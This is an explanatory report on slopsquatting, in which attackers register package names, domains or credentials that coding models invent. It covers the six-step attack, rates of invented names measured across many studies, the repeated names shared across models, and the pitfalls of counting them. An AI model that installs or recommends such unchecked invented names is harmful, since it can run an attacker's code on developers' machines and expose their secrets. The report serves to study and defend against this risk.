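# Security consequences of coding agents inventing dependencies, credentials and endpoints

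## How an invented name turns into a security problem

Code written by language models often refers to things outside the program, such as packages to install, web addresses to contact, and passwords and keys to present. Sometimes the model invents a believable name, in the right format, for something that does not exist. Researchers call this error a hallucination, and most of the time it only wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time. It becomes a security problem because anyone can claim many of these names. If an outsider claims an invented name first, code that uses it can install the outsider's package or contact the outsider's server.

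Coding agents make the problem worse because they are language models that can run commands, edit files and fetch resources while they program. An agent can therefore install a package under an invented name before any person has seen it.

### Packages, registries and install commands

A package is a bundle of reusable code installed by name. Most programmers use packages for tasks such as reading a spreadsheet or drawing a chart, and those packages often need others. The packages a program needs to run are its dependencies. Most packages come from public stores called registries. The two that matter most here are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript.

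Package registries are open by design. PyPI is open to all Python developers for publishing and downloading, and requires only that each project's name be unique (Python Packaging User Guide, *Glossary*). Publishing a public package on npm is free. An email address is enough to open an account, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Both have naming rules, so some unused names cannot be claimed. A registrable name is an unused name that the rules would let an outsider claim.

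A programmer installs a package with a one-line command, such as "pip install" or "npm install" followed by the package's name. The installer looks up the name in the registry, downloads whatever it finds, and does the same for that package's dependencies. The command does not specify who should have written the package or what it should do.

Installing a package can run its author's code immediately. The *Secure installs* documentation for pip, Python's standard installer, warns that by default an installation involves running arbitrary code from the package. *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, explains that when a package arrives as source code, pip runs a build step, which is an ordinary program written by the package's author. This program runs with the user's permissions, so it can read any file that the user can read. Many packages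 come pre-built and skip this step, but their code can still run when a program imports the package, or through special files that Python processes every time it starts, even if nobody ever imports the package.

npm recently made it harder for a malicious package to run code during installation. Until the summer of 2026, a dependency's install scripts ran automatically. Version 12 of npm's command-line tool, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, runs them only if the project explicitly allows it. By default, it also no longer fetches dependencies directly from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a Git dependency could previously get code to run even for users who had switched scripts off. A malicious package's code still runs once the program that installed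 it uses it.

### Why a model produces names that do not exist

Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package-data service Ecosyste.ms, describes a model working from memory as predicting which pieces of text are likely to come next, given the patterns in its training data. The model does not check the package registry. Package names follow strong patterns. Many combine a tool's name with a language's name, or a file format with a word like "parser". A model that has learned these conventions can produce any number of well-formed names, whether or not anyone has published them.

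The most developed general account of such errors is that of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They relate the writing of text to a simpler task, that of sorting statements into valid ones and plausible errors, and prove a lower bound for a model fresh from its first training stage, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

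Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is how often the same model misclassifies statements when used to judge whether they are valid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors, and δ, usually small after this stage, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Where errors vastly outnumber valid statements, err will be at least about twice err_iiv. Spelling errors are rare because spelling follows rules that make valid statements easy to recognize, but people's birthdays follow no such rules. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts wrong answers for at least a fifth of birthday questions.

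Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that abstains.

They do not discuss packages, and their argument applies only partly. Popular package names appear in training text thousands of times, unlike a stranger's birthday. The argument probably does apply to obscure packages, since whether a plausible name is taken is close to an arbitrary fact. The security researcher Bar Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?*, suggested two more mundane causes. A model may mistake the name of a code repository for the name of a package, or recommend a package that existed when its training data was collected but has since disappeared.

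Letting a model look names up helps. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) say in *Package Hallucinations* that retrieval (giving the model looked-up facts) and agents have made hallucinations much less frequent but have not eliminated them. Newer models still invented packages in April 2026, when Churilov's test of five models found that between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions were invented.

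### What can happen to a wrong name

If an install command contains a wrong name and the registry has nothing under that name, the command fails with an error. *PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes a way of preventing invented names, lists the consequences as failed builds, disrupted deployments and extra debugging.

The name may also belong to a real project that does something else. The program then includes unneeded code from a stranger and still lacks the function it was meant to get, though nobody has attacked it. Python makes this mistake easy because a project's name on PyPI need not match the name that programs use to import it. The Glossary gives the example of a project called "foo" whose code programs can import only as "bar". If a model writes a correct import line for "bar" and someone then installs "bar", they get either an error or a different project.

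An invented name becomes dangerous when somebody has registered it to catch people who install it. The command succeeds and the registrant's code runs. On the screen this looks much like the harmless mix-up, and both look like a correct installation. Nesbitt says package names rarely get any check beyond whether the install worked.

An attacker wants the installation to succeed where it would otherwise return an error. Churilov sets out the attack in six steps, following *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). The attacker learns of a name that models invent and publishes a malicious package under it. Later, a developer asks the same model or a related one for code, and the answer contains the name. The developer's installer fetches the package from the registry, and the package's code runs on the developer's machine. The attacker does not have to tamper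 with the model, break into the registry or contact the victim.

The attack works only if the victim's model later produces the name that the attacker registered. This would rarely happen if models invented a different name each time, but Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeated a non-existent name when given the same prompt again. The attack also requires a victim who installs the package without looking closely, which Spracklen and colleagues state as an assumption.

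Checking every name against the list of existing packages catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it. Once an attacker registers the name, it passes the check, so the check misses the harmful inventions. Spracklen and colleagues add that an attacker can write convincing documentation for the fake package, which may mislead even a developer who reads about it first.

### When no person reads the name

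With a chat assistant, a person has to copy the install command and run it. They may stop at a name that looks odd, or remember that the usual package is called something else. This is a weak safeguard. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, observes that millions of developers run pip every day without verifying a package's name, source or contents.

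An agent can by itself do everything from inventing a package name to installing the package. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey that grades coding tools by how independently they work, notes that from its level L3 upwards the agent may both edit the project's list of dependencies and install the package. If the package is malicious, its code then runs wherever the agent runs. *PackMonitor* lists data theft and the compromise of connected systems among the likely consequences. The damage depends on what the code can reach, which on a developer's own computer may include the developer's passwords and keys.

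Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, which in principle gives a person the chance to check it. Usage data for Claude Code, a coding agent, suggest that users do not review these requests very attentively. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Most requests are presumably fine, so a low rejection rate does not prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly everything is unlikely to catch a wrong name that looks plausible.

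In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Its rules, which the developer Simon Willison has quoted, let the agent install packages that the project already declares as dependencies, provided the agent has not changed the list during the session. Otherwise, the agent could add an invented name to the list and then install it as a declared dependency. The permission does not cover names the agent chose itself, and the stated reason is supply-chain risk.

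### Slopsquatting and its older relatives

Slopsquatting is registering a package name that models are known to invent, so that people who trust the model install the registrant's code. It belongs to a family that Spracklen and colleagues call package confusion attacks, and two older attacks in that family help show what is new about it.

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a near-misspelling of a popular package name and waits for people to mistype it. Nesbitt (2025), in *Typosquatting in package managers*, traces the practice back to at least 2016, when a student, Nikolai Tschacher, uploaded packages with slightly wrong names for his bachelor's thesis and reached more than 17,000 machines. A harmless example is the Ruby package "bundle", which Will Leinweber registered in 2011 because people often type "bundle" when they want the tool "bundler". The package does nothing except pull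 in "bundler", and it has had 8 million downloads.

In dependency confusion, an installer fetches a package with the correct name from the wrong registry. Suppose a company called Acme keeps an internal package, "acme-utils", in its private registry at version 1.2.0, and an outsider publishes a package with the same name on the public registry as version 99.0.0. Depending on its settings, Acme's installer may choose the higher version and fetch the outsider's code. Alex Birsan made the technique public in February 2021 after using it to get into more than 35 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, and earning rewards from the companies' bug-bounty schemes.

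As an example of slopsquatting, suppose Acme also runs a weather service but has never published a Python package for it. A developer asks a model for code that fetches the forecast, and the answer begins by installing a package named after the service. The developer copies the name correctly and the installer looks in the right registry, but the model had already made the mistake when it wrote the name. A typosquatter needs a popular target to imitate and a dependency confuser needs to learn a company's internal package names, whereas a slopsquatter needs a name that a model will produce again.

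Nesbitt has speculated that a model trained on leaked company code might suggest a firm's private package name to outsiders, and an attacker could then use that name for dependency confusion. He had seen no documented case.

When OpenAI released its early code model Codex in 2021, the developers rated the risk that it would suggest malicious or misspelt packages as low. Spracklen and colleagues point out that the developers did not explicitly consider invented names. In June 2023 Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, described how attackers could exploit invented package names, under the label "AI package hallucination". He demonstrated the attack by playing both attacker and victim, using ChatGPT and a harmless test package. In March 2024 he wrote in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that almost 30% of his earlier questions to GPT-3.5 turbo had drawn at least one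 invented package.

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. By Nesbitt's account, it came out of a conversation with Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, about registries' logs of failed requests, which record the names that people tried and failed to install. A registry or an attacker could use such logs to find out which invented names are in demand. Nesbitt said that the practice needed a good name, and Larson suggested "slopsquatting", from "slop", slang for careless AI output. Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. Sarah Gooding (2025) had explained the term on the blog of the security company Socket by 8 April, and a few days later Willison (2025) reproduced Nesbitt's definition, which calls slopsquatting "the AI brother of typosquatting".

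### Credentials and endpoints

Packages are the best-studied case, but the same reasoning applies to other identifiers that a model may write from memory. Outsiders can also claim names for code repositories and for skills, which are folders of instructions and code that an agent installs to gain an ability. Web addresses and secrets work a little differently.

An endpoint is a web address at which a program calls a service. Lanyado noted in 2023 that ChatGPT produced addresses that did not exist. The risk depends on which part of the address is wrong. If the model gets a company's domain right and invents the rest, the request reaches that company's server and fails there. If the model invents the domain and nobody owns it, anyone can buy it and receive whatever the program sends. Nesbitt describes a similar human mistake, in which a package's author mistypes the domain of the project's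 homepage and sends visitors to someone else's server. A program that calls an endpoint usually sends more data than a visitor to a homepage does, often including a real key.

A credential is a secret that grants access, such as a password, an API key or a signing key. It protects something only if other people cannot guess it, so good secrets come from random number generators that make every value equally likely. A language model makes some strings far likelier than others. If it invents a password for a new database, an attacker who gives the same model a similar request may get the same password. The attacker doesn't have to register anything, as they would with an invented package. An invented credential also raises no error. When the model sets the password on the database and writes the same one into the program that connects to it, the program works, and the developer has no reason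 to look at the password again.

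## Laboratory measurements of invented package names

A slopsquatter needs models to invent package names fairly often and to repeat the same ones. Researchers have measured both, nearly always by sending a model thousands of programming questions and looking up every package name from its answers in the registry. They count a name as invented if the registry has no such package.

Laboratory studies report two rates of invented package names. The rate per mention is the share of the package names a model gives that are invented. The rate per generation is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. The two rates can differ a good deal for the same model on the same questions, because one answer may mention five packages and another none.

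### The 2024 baseline

Most later work builds on a paper by Spracklen and colleagues, which won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Three were commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and the other 13 were open models, which anyone can download and run, such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. Most of the open models had between 1 and 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. The researchers ran them in compressed form, as people with ordinary hardware tend to.

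For half of the questions, the team picked popular Python and JavaScript topics on Stack Overflow and took the questions with the most votes in each. For the other half, they had a Llama 2 model turn descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into coding tasks. Each model answered 19,200 questions per language. Fourteen models were tested in both languages and two Python-specialized models only in Python, which makes 30 runs and 576,000 code samples.

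Working out which packages a piece of code needs is harder than it sounds, because a Python import line names a module and not the package that supplies it. The team used three methods side by side:

- They read off any install command in the answer. Only 7% of answers had one.
- They gave the model its own code back and asked which packages the code needed, as a developer might after an error message.
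- They gave the model the original question and asked which packages would help to solve it.

The last method's prompt required the model to begin its reply with a package name, even though some tasks needed no package. This may have produced invented names that would not appear in ordinary use.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were missing from lists of PyPI and npm packages compiled in January 2024. These included 205,474 distinct names. Counting every mention, the average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, with 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, with 26.12% and 35.71%. All fourteen models tested in both languages invented names more often in JavaScript.

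Install commands are a separate concern because a developer can paste them straight into a terminal. GPT-4 Turbo's rate in these commands was 3.77% for Python, about the same as elsewhere, but 8.92% for JavaScript (83 of 930 commands), more than double its overall JavaScript rate. The samples are small, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Spracklen and colleagues also tested Lanyado's suggestion that a model may recommend a package that has since disappeared. They found 12,871 packages that had been removed from PyPI, but only 133 of these were among the 76,489 distinct invented Python names (0.17%). Confusion between languages explained more of the names. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, and 0.8% matched packages in the other eight languages they checked.

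They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next piece of text, for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The rate of invented names rose with temperature in all four. For the OpenAI models it rose only slightly between 0 and 1, then steeply up to the maximum of 2, where GPT-3.5 reached 31.8%. The open models allow temperatures up to 5, where they gave more invented names than real ones. These extremes matter little in practice because most people run models at 0.7 to 1. An invented name is often the model's most probable output, and when the researchers changed other settings to stop the models from picking improbable text, the rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average.

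All 16 models invented more Python package names when asked about topics or packages popular in 2023 than when asked about older ones, by about 10% on average. The researchers attribute the difference partly to training data that ends before the newer packages appear. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses the comparison, but the paper's summary and discussion of the result both describe recent topics as harder.)

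### Which names come back

To see whether inventions repeat, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had already drawn an invented package name and asked the model each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and between one and nine times in the remaining 18%. Models seem to repeat some wrong names very reliably and give many others only once by accident, and only the reliably repeated names are of much use to an attacker.

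This is probably the paper's most important result for security, but it has limits. The researchers repeated each question word for word, whereas a victim would use their own words, and they did not test how often a name recurs when the question is rephrased. The result also comes from the four older models. Churilov later took only one answer per question from each of his newer models, so his data do not show how often those models repeat an invented name.

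Overlap between models was low in 2024. In Spracklen and colleagues' Python tests, 81% of the distinct invented names were produced by only one model each. This surprised them because the test included several models from the same families, which presumably share training data. The low overlap is probably partly because the weaker models produced enormous numbers of names that appeared only once, and a count of distinct names gives each of those the same weight as a name that every model repeats.

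The team also measured how many single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn each invented name into the nearest real package name. Only 13.4% of the invented names were within two edits of a real one, 37.9% needed three to five, and 48.6% needed six or more, which suggests that most were not simple misspellings. A registry that looked only for near-misspellings, as it might to catch typosquatters, would miss a large share of them.

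### Newer models in April 2026

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models between 22 and 28 April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The figures here come from the fourth version of his paper, dated November 2026. For that version he checked every name against the live registries, which lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. "Refusals" are answers in which the model declined or gave no usable code.

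| Model | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention | Both, per mention | Both, per generation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

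GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per generation, mostly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without packages cannot contain an invented one. Among its answers with usable code, about 3.1% contained an invented package, which is in the middle of the group. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

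Churilov compares the best rate, Haiku 4.5's 3.63%, with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in 2024 and calls them practically level, but the GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python. Haiku 4.5 invented 4.38% of package names in Python, somewhat more than GPT-4 Turbo had two years before, and 2.04% in JavaScript, about half its Python rate. The methods also differ, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines and never asked a model to list packages. The data suggest that good models improved at JavaScript over those two years, but show no improvement at Python.

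The order of the two languages has therefore reversed, and all five models now do worse in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points per mention. Churilov guesses that npm names are more uniform and that Python's mixture of naming styles gives models more ways to form a plausible wrong name. Some of the gap may come from how he counted. He excluded import names that belong to real packages with a different name, but his list covers only about 1,157 common ones, and such mismatches occur mostly in Python.

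In this group, the gap between open and commercial models has also disappeared. DeepSeek V3.2, whose parameters anyone can download, has a rate within the range of the commercial models. But it is only one model, and a very large one. The open models of 2024 were mostly small and compressed, so the old gap may have been due more to size than to openness. Churilov limits the finding to leading models and expects that smaller ones still in use may have rates like those of 2024. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a test of coding models that run on the user's own machine, is consistent with this. Across 385 runs, the models gave 823 package names, and a classifier flagged 179 as invented. About half of the 179, or roughly 11% of all the names, were not on PyPI.

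Questions about 2023 still led to more invented package names than questions about earlier years, at 3.10% against 2.28% for Stack Overflow questions and 5.44% against 4.79% for model-written tasks. This casts some doubt on the earlier explanation for newer topics, because by April 2026 the 2023 topics were at least two years old and probably well inside the training data. Perhaps less has been written about packages that became popular late.

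Churilov's rates could be too low, because Spracklen and colleagues published their questions in January 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training. There seems to be no published measurement yet of models released after April 2026, and the rates of the strongest current models are unknown.

### Why different models invent the same name

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in his data, but by his counts they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42%. Most of the distinct names therefore came from one or a few models, as in 2024, but a large part of what users see comes from a short list common to all five. An attacker who registered one of these 104 names could reach customers of four companies.

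Outsiders can register only some of the 104 names. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix reserved for the organisation behind Ember, a JavaScript framework. The security company Socket judged that the other twelve npm names could be registered. The number of available PyPI names is uncertain because PyPI's security team reported that 41 names on an earlier version of the list were available but did not say which.

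Churilov suggests two reasons for the agreement. The first is that companies train their models on much the same public text, in which tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname. If enough pages do this, every model learns the same wrong name. The second is that models apply naming conventions too broadly. Ember names its modules as if each were a separate npm package, although it ships them all in one, so a model that has learned the pattern tries to install each module separately.

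He tested neither explanation directly, but other work fits them. In *HFUZZER*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran an automated test on nine models, most of them from 2024, and found 190 non-existent names that more than one model gave, plus 176 that were real packages in another language. One name came from all nine models, and seventeen names each came from more than half of them. The team believes that most shared names come from the training data, since the models' designs differ. They also noticed that models often built package names from technical terms in the task, especially where a package of that name existed in another language, which looks more like a stretched convention.

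The clearest evidence comes from Rust, whose packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) distinguished between cases where a model mistook a real module, usually part of Rust's standard library, for a separate crate and cases where no such module existed. For each pair of models, they measured overlap by dividing the number of shared names by the number of distinct names the two had produced. Overlap averaged 0.44 for the mistaken modules and 0.16 for the other names. Models agreed more on real modules, whose names they could all have learned from the same documentation, than on names they made up from scratch. On the same measure, Churilov's five models averaged 0.22 for all their invented names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, at 0.34, and he cannot say whether that reflects common training text or similar habits.

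If shared text is the main cause, a company that retrains its own model will not remove the name from anyone else's.

The shared names are also unusually close to real ones. Of the 104, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, and these make up most of the shared mentions. Churilov warns against reading much into longer distances. Although 81 of the 104 are within two edits of a registered name, npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI 857,000, so a great many random short strings would be that close too. The same caution applies to the distances that Spracklen and colleagues reported, though a more crowded registry would only have made their invented names look closer to real ones.

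### Other languages, smaller models and other questions

Most of this research covers Python and JavaScript, and the results differ for other languages. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on JavaScript, Python and Rust and measured the share of answers with at least one invented package. The rate depended on the language, the size of the model and how specific the request was, and larger models generally had lower rates.

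Zheng and colleagues found different results for Rust. They gave 2,794 coding tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and three open models, and 22.23% of the 48,494 crate references in their answers were to nonexistent crates. Gemini had the lowest rate, at 16.18%, and Claude the highest, at 26.90%. The open models had a slightly lower average rate than the commercial ones. Size made no detectable difference across six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, which all had rates between 18.78% and 21.62%. Temperature made no significant difference either. Excluding the mistaken modules, 86% of the invented names were within five edits of a real crate, compared with 51% for Python in 2024, and in a third of cases the model had left out a hyphen.

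These Rust rates do not measure the same danger as the Python rates. A Python developer who sees an unfamiliar import may well install a package of that name. A Rust program downloads a crate only if somebody lists it in a separate file, and the researchers examined only the source code. They say that an invented crate in the code is not direct evidence that a malicious one would be downloaded. Modules mistaken for crates made up 45% of the inventions, and the researchers consider these less likely to lead to a malicious package.

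The evidence on size is mixed even within the 2024 baseline. Among the three DeepSeek models in Spracklen and colleagues' test, the smallest had the lowest rate of invented package names in Python (13.63%, against 16.53% for the largest) but the highest in JavaScript (27.45%, against 17.12%). Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 invented more than Llama 3, although it is generally the better programmer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov has no explanation for this. Size probably helps across a wide range, such as from a one-billion-parameter model to a leading commercial one, but it is a poor guide for choosing between two similar models.

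Compressing a model can matter more. *Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked Qwen models of five sizes for the shell commands that install packages in the Go programming language. It tested each model at full precision and in two compressed forms, which store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits. On questions from Stack Overflow, the smallest model invented 40.60% of its packages at full precision, 43.04% at 8 bits and 96.11% at 4 bits. The paper concludes that compression consistently makes things worse, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 34.00% to 10.21% at 4 bits, and nobody has explained why.

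A Go package usually goes by the web address of its code repository, most often on GitHub, so a model that invents a Go package invents a repository address. The Qwen models knew the general form of these addresses but got the repository wrong. For one compressed model that the team examined closely, more than half of the GitHub addresses led nowhere. Anyone can open a GitHub account under an unclaimed name, so an outsider could create many of the missing repositories. The true rates of invented packages are probably somewhat lower, because the team tested only whether an address responded to a web request, and Go can sometimes download a package from an address that does not respond. One string that looked like a placeholder, which the team had not classed as an address, also led to a real package.

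How researchers choose their questions may affect the rate more than which model they test. Zhao and colleagues used a form of fuzzing, which means feeding a system large numbers of automatically varied inputs to provoke failures, but their average rates per generation ran from only 0.26% for GPT-4o to 16.47% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o is older than any of Churilov's models, and its rate was about a tenth of theirs. This does not show that models have become ten times worse, because Zhao's team started from descriptions of the 100 most popular Python packages, which models recall well, and asked for the install commands in a separate step. In a longer run of 10,000 rounds, they found 46 distinct invented names from GPT-4o, 11 of which belonged to real packages in other languages. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was only 0.66%, largely because it often refused to write any code.

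A made-up package name in the question can also lead a model to write code that uses packages that don't exist. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Putting made-up names into the question raised hallucination rates by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby the rates reached 81% to 95%. Leading models may resist better than these small ones, but a developer may well paste in a name from a forum post or another model's answer and ask for code that uses it.

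### What a single question cannot show about an agent

In nearly all of these tests, a model answers one question from memory and cannot search, check the registry or see whether its install command works. A coding agent may be able to do all three. Churilov explicitly excludes such agents, noting that retrieval could eliminate the invented names. His rates are best read as a measure of how often leading models invent package names when relying on memory alone.

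An agent could do better than that by searching the registry before it chooses, using packages already in the project's list of dependencies, or looking for the right package when an installation fails. But a test in which every invented name is unregistered cannot show how an agent behaves when an attacker has registered one of them and no error appears. Looking things up also carries a risk, because an attacker can poison the material that a model retrieves, as Djire and colleagues point out.

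The risk per project may also be higher than the rate per answer, because an agent makes many decisions in one job. If an agent gave 25 answers like those in Churilov's test, each with Claude Sonnet 4.6's 2.75% chance of containing an invented name, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one invented name would be 1 − (1 − 0.0275)^25, or about 50%. Errors are surely not independent, and most of an agent's steps involve no new package, so the real figure for a typical job could be far lower.

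The published rates also don't separate writing a package name in code from installing the package, which are distinct steps for an agent. Spracklen and colleagues found install commands in only 7% of answers, so most of their package names came from follow-up questions that users may never ask. An agent that needs to run its program has to turn import lines into install commands, and it can make a mistake at that step even when the code is correct. Zhao and colleagues saw GPT-4o invent packages both in the code and while helping to set up the environment to run it. Researchers can learn how often an agent would install an attacker's package only by letting it run the commands and recording what it installs.

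## How counting rules change the measured rate

Almost all the rates above depend on looking names up in the registry's list, which can overcount or undercount invented names. A name can be missing from the list although the model did nothing wrong, and an invented name can be listed because somebody has registered it. The corrections in the fourth version of Churilov's paper lowered each model's rate by about one percentage point, which is more than the difference between most pairs of models he tested.

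### Standard-library modules

Python's standard library is a large set of modules, such as os, math and json, that any program can import without installing anything. PyPI does not list these modules, so checking names against PyPI alone counts them as invented. Djire and colleagues measured this effect on eight small models. They gave each model 1,000 Python tasks, asked only for a list of packages, and compared the names with PyPI's list of 4 March 2026, with and without the standard library added.

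At default settings, 32.3% of the names were counted as invented when the list of real names left out the standard library, and 24.7% when the list included it, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference reached 9.4 points (28.4% against 19.0%) with self-refinement, in which the models checked and rewrote their own answers. In Ruby it never exceeded 2.5 points. Leaving out the standard library can also change which of two methods looks better. Always choosing the most probable next token produced a lower rate than self-refinement when the library was left out (27.4% against 28.4%), but a very slightly higher one when it was included.

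The paper's conclusion that earlier work overstated Python rates by up to 9.4 points goes too far, because the team measured the error on its own models and prompts and did not recount anyone else's data. An error of that size is impossible for the commercial models of 2024. The highest Python rate that Spracklen and colleagues found among the three OpenAI models was 5.76%, and a rate cannot be overstated by more than its own size. Their install commands also suggest that the error was small for these models. Standard modules need no installation and should rarely appear in install commands, yet GPT-4's rate was 4.04% in those commands and 4.05% overall. The error could be larger for some of the open models. DeepSeek 6.7B's rate was 10.47% in install commands and 16.61% overall, and standard modules may explain part of the gap. Models may also write install commands mostly for packages they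 are less likely to get wrong.

Churilov checked his own data for this problem and found that none of the 3,445 distinct names his earlier versions had treated as possible inventions matched a standard module in recent Python or Node.js versions. He gives no reason, but the way the two studies collect names may explain this. Churilov reads install commands and import lines. Python programs often import os and json, so these modules must have appeared many times in his roughly 100,000 Python answers, and some step must have removed them before he listed his candidates. This is a common precaution. For example, the detector in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) discards standard modules before it looks anything up on PyPI. Djire and colleagues instead told the models to reply only with packages. If a task needs only the standard library,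 a model is likely to reply with the name of a standard module, which enters the count unless the researchers filter it out.

The two results are therefore compatible, but it is unclear whether the 2024 rates contain the error. Spracklen and colleagues' method could have produced it, because about 98% of GPT-4 Turbo's Python names came from asking the model for a list of packages, and one of the tasks was to write a simple web server with a module from the standard library. Their paper describes no filter. But Churilov followed their extraction approach, and if his filter came with their published code, their rates were filtered too. Nobody seems to have published a recount of the 2024 names.

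### Import names, old lists and malformed names

A simple lookup of import lines counts a correct import as an invention when the import name differs from the package name. The image library Pillow, for example, is imported as `PIL`. Such mismatches caused most of the detector's mistakes in *Names Can Hurt*, which used a hand-written list of 24 common cases to correct them.

Correct import lines that had been counted as errors were also the largest part of Churilov's correction. They involved only 54 distinct names, but the five models used those names 906 times, which is 57% of all the mentions he removed. They distorted the list of names that all five models share even more. In his earlier data, that list had 121 PyPI names, 26 of which came only from correct import lines. Models that know Python well all write the same correct line, so a lookup that treats it as an error makes it look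 as if they all invented the same name. Churilov still counts a name if it appears even once as something to install, because pip would then fetch whatever the registry holds under exactly that name.

A list of known packages can cause errors by being too old or too new. Churilov's earlier versions used the lists that Spracklen and colleagues had published with their data, so any package that first appeared between those lists and his test in April 2026 looked invented. When he checked the live registries in November, 161 of the distinct names belonged to packages that had existed before a model named them. The documentation of garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, warns that its default list of PyPI packages dates from 9 December 2021, so a model that correctly recommends a newer package may fail the test. It also warns that a list newer than the model's training data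 can make an invented name look real, because somebody may since have published a package under that name. To avoid both errors, Churilov compared the date on which each package first appeared with the time of the model's answer.

A program that searches text for package names also picks up strings that no registry would accept, such as pieces of file paths, template placeholders, and strings with spaces or line breaks. These made up 927 of Churilov's 3,445 candidates, more than a quarter. Some are real mistakes by the model, but nobody can register them, so they belong in a measure of broken code rather than slopsquatting risk.

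The combined effect of these rules is clear in the counts for Claude Haiku 4.5. Churilov's earlier versions counted 1,394 invented mentions for this model, which the recount sorted as follows.

| What the mention turned out to be | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package that already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that no registry accepts | 44 |
| Unknown | 11 |
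| Spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |
| Invented | 1,098 |

The model mentioned packages about 30,200 times in all, so its rate fell from 4.62% to 3.63%. Churilov counted a name as absent only if two ways of querying the registry both found nothing, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He marked a name "unknown" if the results disagreed or if he could not tell whether the package was published before the model's answer. Counting all eleven unknown mentions as inventions would raise the rate only to 3.67%.

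The corrections affected some models more than others. They removed 169 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's mentions because the names were invalid, almost four times as many as for Haiku, and narrowed the gap between the two models from 0.79 points to about 0.45.

### Invented names that are already registered

The opposite error, counting an invented name as real because a squatter has registered it, is harder to correct. Because of this error, Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound.

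Counting every registered name as real probably lowers the measured rate only slightly. Of the 2,282 distinct names invented by the models Churilov tested, 25 had an entry on PyPI or npm about six months later, so a plain lookup at that point would have counted them as real. Churilov catches these cases by comparing the registration date with the date of the model's answer, but this misses names that a squatter registered before the answer. One of the names he removed from the shared list as "already existing" was a placeholder that npm puts up after it takes down a malicious package. A nearly correct rate can therefore still leave out the names most likely to do harm.

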